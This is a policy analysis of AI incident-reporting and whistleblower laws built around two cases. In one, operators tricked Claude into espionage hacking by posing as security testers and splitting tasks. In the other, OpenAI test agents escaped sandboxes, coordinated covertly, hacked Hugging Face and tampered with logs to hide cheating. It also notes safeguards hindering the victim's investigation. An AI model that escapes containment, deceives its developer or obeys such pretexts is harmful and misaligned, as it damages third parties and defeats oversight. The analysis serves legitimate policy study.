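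It will be hard to tell when AI systems are helping to build new models with "little human involvement", as Lau and colleagues put it. A company could keep an engineer in charge who officially checks every change but approves 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. A useful audit would need to measure how often staff rejected a change, how long they spent on it and whether they could have understood it in that time.

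The July bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The bill lapses in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce some version of it. They will have new allies. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills.

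### Senate bills and a halt to advanced development

In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce their own bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and preempt state laws. The Senate left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

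Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, took a separate route in July by proposing the Secure AI Development Act, which combined compulsory government testing before deployment with voluntary incident reporting (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). This addresses misuse by customers better than loss of control inside the company, because a developer could choose not to report an agent that escaped during research.

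At the start of October, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator can block a bill when its sponsor tries to pass it without a full vote, so the setback is weak evidence of how much support the bill had. That month Warner and fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which will lapse in January too. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents the act as part of a push for stronger federal oversight after warnings about rogue agents.

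A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would apply to every developer, and the approval requirement that replaced it would be close to a licence.

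The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could easily be modified to reach human-level performance would also count. Companies that broke the rules could face forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

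The ban depends on what a system can do, so it applies whether a dictator directs the system or it acts alone. During the pause, officials would not have to identify any particular danger. The new agency would also monitor models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

The definition is the bill's weak point. Current models already outperform most people at many mental tasks but fail at others that people find easy, so a strict official might decide that a leading model was already illegal, while a lenient one might never find a model that qualified. The pause also has no fixed end date in the summary. If the president refused to staff the agency, or the Senate refused to confirm its head, development could stay paused for years. A political dispute unrelated to safety would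 then decide the matter, though some supporters might welcome the delay. Criminals would also still have existing open-weight models, so a pause would do more to prevent future dangers than to reduce current misuse.

The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The new Democratic majorities make regulation in general more likely, but the president can still veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, supporters would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that Trump opposes would therefore need substantial Republican support, which is easier to imagine for audits than for a halt.

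## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Three states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Who must report, and how quickly

California, New York and Illinois each require every developer of a model above the 10^26 compute threshold to report incidents, whatever the developer's revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial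 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Developers in New York and Illinois will have only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only definite incidents, before legislators negotiated the stricter version.

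Suppose engineers suspect on a Wednesday that an agent has deleted its own logs to deceive them, but need three more weeks to prove it. If the incident is reportable, a New York developer would probably have to report it by that Saturday. A California developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it had proof, and report it five weeks after the engineers first suspected it.

All three laws also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

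California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits as Illinois, after an amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the California and Illinois fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A company with a frontier model and no customers would have to report an incident, but would face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.

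### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in virtually identical words, as a comparison with the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) confirms. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
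- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means one of the disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

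SB 53 therefore counts loss of control as a separate category of incident only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury. A loss of control that hurts nobody can still qualify under another category if the model deceived its developer in the way described, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. But an agent could move $900 million out of a bank without deceiving its developer, and the incident would fall into none of the four categories.

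The injury condition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If an agent gets into a hospital's systems without deceiving its developer and might start switching off equipment, the state laws may not require a report until a patient has been hurt.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the same four categories but removes the injury condition from two of them, so any unauthorised access to the weights would count, as would any "loss of control of such model". The developer would have to report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A late report could cost any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, up to $1 million a day.

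Removing the condition lets officials hear about an escape while they can still respond. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. A broad reading would include an agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone. If a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and disobey in one of every 100,000, it would have to report 100 incidents a day. Officials would probably read the phrase more narrowly, but a company facing large fines would want to know how narrowly. Congress could define the term, or let companies report minor cases together once a month.

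### Representative Moran's bill

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act of 2026 covers dangerous capabilities as well as events. According to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it.

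The reportable events cover both misuse and loss of control. They include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. The announcement mentions no minimum number of injuries.

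The bill covers models based on capability instead of a fixed compute threshold, so it could apply to a small biological model, but only after Commerce designates that model. A developer could therefore discover something alarming in a model the government doesn't know about and have no duty to report it.

| Text | Reports go to | Deadline | When loss of control counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | If it causes death or bodily injury |
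| RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Always |
| Moran bill (pending) | Secretary of Commerce | Seven days from discovery | If the model tries to evade oversight or resist shutdown |

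### What a near miss would trigger

The texts differ most on dangerous incidents in which nobody is hurt. The table applies each text to five such cases. Courts have not yet interpreted any of the definitions, so some answers are uncertain.

| Near miss | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent openly copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy | No report | Report | Probably a report |
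| An agent edits its logs during real work to hide what it did | Report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report on the same condition, or as loss of control | Probably a report |
| Hackers steal a model's weights and have not used them | No report | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No report | Probably no report, unless staff also lose control of it | Unclear |
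| A user gets a model's help to make a nerve agent, and police arrest him before he releases it | No report | No report | Perhaps, if the case reveals a dangerous capability |

The nerve agent case exposes a gap in the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors dropped the injury requirement for loss of control and theft, but misuse still counts as an incident only if it causes a catastrophe. The police would know about the arrest, but the developer might be the only one who knows how its safeguards failed and whether other users had found the same way around them. Congress could fix this by expanding the definition of an incident to include any case in which a user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains serious help with a weapon.

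### Why reporting can serve both risks

A report to any of the three states needs to include only the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to identify who was responsible or explain why the model behaved as it did.

A reporting rule that covers both misuse and loss of control is useful in the first days after an incident. Suppose a developer finds that one of its models attacked 30 companies overnight from a customer's account. The customer may have ordered the attacks, someone may have stolen the account, or the model may have gone far beyond a harmless instruction. Officials can warn other companies about the software flaw the model used before anyone knows which of these happened.

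Reports from several developers can also reveal a pattern. A company whose agent switches off its logging may treat this as an ordinary bug. If three companies report the same thing in a month, the agency has reason to look for a common cause, such as a popular training method.

The state definitions lose some of this advantage because they make developers draw conclusions early. The deception category requires both that a model deceived someone and that catastrophic risk increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company often can't tell whether either happened until somebody investigates. They would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Examples include an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safeguards.

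A test like that would catch more near misses of both kinds, though a company could claim that an embarrassing event had taught it nothing new. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to refine the categories by regulation as it learns which events matter. They would also let companies send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

### Events that go unreported and reports that lead nowhere

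SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't prescribe any particular monitoring. A company with poor monitoring may therefore miss incidents and have little to report. This is a bigger problem for loss of control than for misuse, because crime victims usually complain, while a misaligned agent may hide what it has done.

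The exception for evaluations is reasonable up to a point. Researchers often provoke deception deliberately in tests, and an agency doesn't need a report each time they succeed. The exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a coding test could still trigger a report. But under the state laws, the developer doesn't have to report an alarming result from a deception test as an incident.

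The regular summaries of internal risk may catch some of these results, but they only have to cover "any assessment" the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum for such assessments, a company has an incentive to do fewer or less thorough ones.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, a limit that CalMatters (2025) noted soon after SB 53 passed. Some secrecy is defensible, as it is for test results, and it encourages companies to be frank. But developers can't learn from other companies' incidents if they don't hear about them.

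California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Neither state's law gives the same permission for summaries of internal risk, but New York's does. Arnold and Llerena think this information may matter most for national security, and that it loses much of its value if it stays inside a state agency.

State officials must review the reports developers send, but the reporting provisions don't require them to investigate, warn potential victims or intervene. SB 53 doesn't explicitly give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand more details. The office collects reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which seems a more obvious place for a report about hacking than for one about a pathogen.

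The federal bills do slightly more. Moran's bill would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so an inattentive federal office would not be the only reader. Neither requirement would stop a dangerous model, which the FRONTIER Act addresses in a separate provision on emergency orders.

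### How California's law has worked so far

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has been in force long enough to be tested by a real incident. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. An office spokesperson said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

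Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the cases triggered the law, and that OpenAI had disclosed its own voluntarily. The public therefore learned of the incidents mainly from Hugging Face and from companies that chose to disclose them. A company that said nothing might have avoided much criticism.

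Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check because the reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries from January 1, 2027, but New York's first summary isn't due until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, so California may learn more than the reporting rules required companies to disclose.

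In August OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The flaw in the law is real, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in repairing its reputation.

Changing the incident definition would require a new law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. The incident definition matters outside California because New York and Illinois copied it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere.

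### Which whistleblowers state law protects

Reporting rules depend on a company's willingness to admit an incident. If the company won't admit one, whistleblower protection helps by letting an employee go to the authorities with less fear of losing her job.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

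If a company punishes an employee after she makes a disclosure, she must show that the disclosure contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the employee may recover her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

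These protections are strong but cover few people. An engineer who keeps the servers running may be the first to notice that an AI agent is sending files to an unknown address. Assessing catastrophic risk is not her job, so she is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reasonably believes she is exposing a violation of law, but an escape that hurts nobody may not break any law. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that the company may not even have to report such an escape, which weakens her protection as well.

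SB 53's list of recipients also omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. An employee who wants the law's protection needs to choose carefully whom to tell, perhaps with a lawyer's help.

Illinois protects more people than California. SB 315 repeats California's rules for covered employees and adds the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients. It also amends the general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The general act already protects employees who tell a government agency about what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to the public. The server engineer would probably qualify under that act. But many of the leading developers have their main offices in California.

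New York's RAISE Act appears to leave whistleblower protection to general employment law. Public.Law's contents page for the original act, *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act*, lists no section on whistleblowers. New York's labour law protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

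Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect both employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. Covering contractors could matter a great deal for loss of control, because developers often hire outside specialists to test models, and those specialists may be the first to see dangerous behaviour.

The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Unlike SB 53, it would not require a worker to connect the danger to a catastrophic risk. Workers could report to federal regulators, the Attorney General, Congress or their own managers.

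A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. An employment contract could not waive these rights. The protections would apply nationwide.

Companies can fairly object that broad whistleblower protection may expose trade secrets, and that a worker who sees only part of a project may misunderstand it. Both problems are smaller when workers disclose to officials instead of the public. An official can ask the company for its explanation, and a mistaken tip takes up only an afternoon. The greater difficulty is finding officials who understand AI well enough to recognise a serious tip.

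### Why loss of control depends more on insiders

People outside an AI company can often detect misuse. A DNA supplier may notice a strange order, a bank may notice missing money, and the police may find a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Early evidence of loss of control is more likely to be something only people inside the company can see, such as a few odd lines in a log, a test result that nobody can reproduce, or an argument between engineers about whether an agent meant to disable its monitor.

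A developer also has more reason to play down evidence of loss of control than evidence of misuse. It can say that a customer who used its model to commit a crime broke its rules, but it has nobody else to blame if its own agent escapes. Admitting the problem could also delay an expensive model. Managers may sincerely convince themselves that the escape was a bug, so an employee who disagrees needs somewhere to take her evidence.

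Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. Signing a public letter with many others is much safer than handing over evidence about one's own employer, so the letter doesn't show that existing whistleblower protections are enough. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about reports from employees covered by SB 53, which may give a first idea of how often people use the law's protections.

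Whistleblowing also requires a person to see the evidence. If AI agents do most of a company's research and other agents read the logs, there may be no employee who knows enough to report anything. Legislators could require developers to assign named employees to regularly read samples of the logs themselves.

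## Two cyber intrusions run by AI: one misuse, one loss of control

Reporting laws can treat the same kind of hack differently depending on who or what carried it out, as two attacks show. In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. In both attacks AI agents did most of the work and took passwords and private data. People chose the targets of the first attack, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack anyone outside the test.

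### The espionage campaign

Most public information about the 2025 campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

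Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators tricked it. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

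Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It published a report in November, about two months after it first noticed the campaign. The report did not name the victims or estimate their losses. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the full damage may be greater.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the 2026 case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release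 carried out most of the attack.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages on an internal software service, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report describes stolen credentials, access to limited internal data and the download of four private code repositories. The agents had also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. At OpenAI, they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

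Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to July 13, a period that leaves out most of the early warning signs.

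Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

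Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on July 19, eleven days after the agents had got back onto the internet. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned the credentials had already been cancelled. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

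### Would either company have had to report?

SB 53 was not yet in force in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so only one of the four answers below concerns a law that applied at the time of the intrusion. All four assume that the models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably not: no known casualties and no evidence of $1 billion in losses | Probably not, for the same reasons |
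| Loss of control | No: Claude did what its users wanted | Yes, but SB 53 also requires death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer by the model | No: the users deceived the model | Yes, but perhaps without the required increase in catastrophic risk |
| Report due under SB 53? | No | Probably not |
| Report due under the FRONTIER Act? | Probably not | Yes |

The remaining category, unauthorised access to a model's weights, does not change any of these answers. It does not cover the spies, who used Claude through ordinary accounts. In the Hugging Face case, SB 53 would again require an injury for the category to apply, and the FRONTIER Act would already require a report because of the loss of control.

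Whether the U.S. House of Representatives bill and SB 53 cover the espionage campaign depends on the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which is the House bill's wording and almost the same as SB 53's. The campaign may not involve the kind of conduct SB 53 covers, because SB 53 excludes cyberattacks with meaningful human oversight and the operators approved each main step. But a court might decide that two minutes of approval after four hours of hacking is not meaningful oversight.

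The FRONTIER Act's provision on cyber weapons might cover the attack code that Claude wrote. But publicly available help doesn't count, and Anthropic found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

Even if the conduct qualified, the harm probably would not. Trade secrets are property and can be worth billions, but a company still has its secrets after a spy copies them, so lawyers could dispute whether it has lost any property. They could also dispute whether attacks on 30 organisations were a single incident.

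Claude was following its customers' instructions when they tricked it into hacking, which suggests misuse rather than loss of control. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so one could still argue that Anthropic lost control of Claude. But under that reading, a developer would have to file a report whenever a customer got a model to break its rules.

The Hugging Face attack is much easier to classify under the federal bill, which counts any "loss of control of such model". The agents left their sandboxes and attacked a company that OpenAI had not told them to attack. This is clearly a loss of control in the wide sense, and the bill does not require the narrow sense.

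Nobody was injured, so the incident falls outside SB 53's loss-of-control category and could qualify only under the deception category. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

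OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, which supports treating it as reportable. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and a skeptical official could argue that nothing they did made mass death or a billion-dollar loss more likely. California's emergency office has said that the attack fell below the threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that whether the attack was reportable under the state laws "seems far from clear", which fits the wording of those laws better than California's answer does.

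### When the clock would have started

Even under the FRONTIER Act, it isn't obvious when OpenAI would have had to report. The 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI learned such facts in stages:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorised internet access.
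- On June 27 responders traced an alert to the hacking test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5 responders found evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control of the internal service, and took the service offline. Testing resumed on July 7.
- On July 19 another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

If the July 5 discovery counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the reporting period started on July 19 instead, the report would have been due by July 22, after the damage was done and OpenAI had gone public.

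OpenAI could argue for the later date because the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. But other employees did, and the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Congress could treat a company as knowing whatever its safety and security staff know. Otherwise, a company whose teams rarely talk would get more time to report.

The victim may also know about an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face had seen more than 17,000 automated actions by July 16, when it wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had predicted, according to KQED. It could not tell whether the attacker was a foreign spy agency or a test that had gone wrong. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have told officials what it knew. But under the federal bill, officials must review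 developers' reports and only "may" review others. If the bill required them to review victims' reports too, they could have started asking AI companies about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

### The political response to each attack

The espionage campaign mostly led to questions. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about it. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that companies were manipulating Murphy because they wanted open-source models regulated out of existence.

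The Hugging Face attack led to proposals within days. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September state legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

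Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to add rules to the bill on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. In August he said that the bill assumed developers would contain their models but that he wanted "explicit containment prescription guidelines", according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He was still asking for advice on what the guidelines should require and hoped to work on the bill in September.

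The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on September 3. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. These would cover security tests, tamper-proof logs of what agents do, and a continuously updated inventory of every agent. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill's supporters include security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which might sell more products if it passed.

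On September 30 Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". According to Hawley, OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear. Painter testified that the attack was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the test and hide it. Senators Joni Ernst and Gary Peters worried that slowing AI development would help China. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate uncontrolled.

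The hearing also covered a deliberate attack, though it got less attention. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attempt to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

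### What the new proposals would miss

In 2026 the attack that got Congress's attention came from a loss of control, and several of the resulting proposals would do little about people who attack on purpose. People who favour broad AI laws usually worry about the opposite, that a misuse disaster will produce rules that cover only misuse.

Containment rules would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the model had not escaped. Anthropic sells Claude to customers who connect it to the internet and to their own tools, and the spies used it in that normal setting for an illegal purpose. Containment rules for developers are no more effective against open-weight models, because whoever downloads a model decides where it runs.

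The Stop Rogue AI Act has a similar weakness. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, wants companies to identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", but a spy agency will not put its agents on an inventory. The standards could still help potential victims, because a company that has listed its own agents may find it easier to spot one that doesn't belong.

In OpenAI's case, tamper-proof logs would have been useful, since the agents tried to interfere with the logs. An inventory would have added less, because OpenAI already knew it was running thousands of agents but did not know what they were doing.

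Senator Mark Warner's bill on agent vendors might reach further. Sabin reports that it would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to assess vendors' security practices. The bill would address campaigns like the one run through Claude if assessors checked how quickly vendors catch customers who use their agents for crime. It would do little about attackers who download a free model and run it themselves.

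The gap around open-weight models will probably become more serious. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable hacking abilities soon, and warns in its technical report that attackers may start using collectives of agents. The July agents found each other by accident and sometimes got in each other's way. A criminal group could give thousands of agents a message board and a common target from the start, with no developer monitoring them.

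Safeguards that developers strengthen after a misuse incident can make it harder to respond to a loss of control. Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 partly by improving its filters for hacking. When the victim of the OpenAI attack tried to investigate, refusals by American models hindered its work and it had to use a Chinese model instead, according to a letter released by Sen. Schiff's office (2026). Requests to analyse an attack can look like requests to carry one out. Developers could reduce the problem by giving security teams vetted access before an emergency, but they would have to vet carefully because the GTG-1002 operators had pretended to be such a team.

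Some responses would suit both attacks. The utility in Monterrey would have been just as safe if the agent guessing its passwords had escaped from a laboratory instead of being misused by a person. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House could also look into both kinds of attack. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to assess the causes whenever AI systems "malfunction or are compromised", so members could get involved before the cause was known. However, the caucus can only inform Congress and cannot make a company answer its questions.

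### Was it just a security failure?

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) argues that the July attack happened because a company ran a dangerous test on a badly protected network and did not take its own alarms seriously enough, and that it had little to do with rogue AI. If this is right, Congress may need ordinary cybersecurity rules more than a new law about AI.

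Good evidence supports this view. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same shared credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. Staff could have stopped the test on June 27. They took the compromised service offline on July 5, but testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

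In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) also blames the company's decisions and calls the attack "a foreseeable governance failure". But he concludes that Congress should require testing before release, independent assessments and incident reports, so blaming the company doesn't necessarily lead to a modest remedy.

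The security explanation does not account for why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about by July 6, but within days agents had found new ones and rebuilt the message board. This persistence alone does not prove that the models were misaligned, since a determined human hacker might have done the same. Their training provides better evidence. OpenAI found that, during one training run behind the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other unauthorised messages. The training process had also rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI had therefore been making its agents more likely to break out of the sandbox it relied on to contain them.

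Both explanations are needed. Better isolation might have held these agents, and agents that stopped when a task proved impossible would have been safe even in a weak sandbox. More skilled models could still find new flaws in their sandboxes if a law dealt only with isolation, while a law limited to alignment would depend on tests that nobody yet fully trusts.

Security is the better place for lawmakers to start, because an inspector can check whether a test network has a route to the internet. Security duties also help against misuse, since measures that keep an agent from breaking out of a laboratory may also make it harder for a thief to get in.

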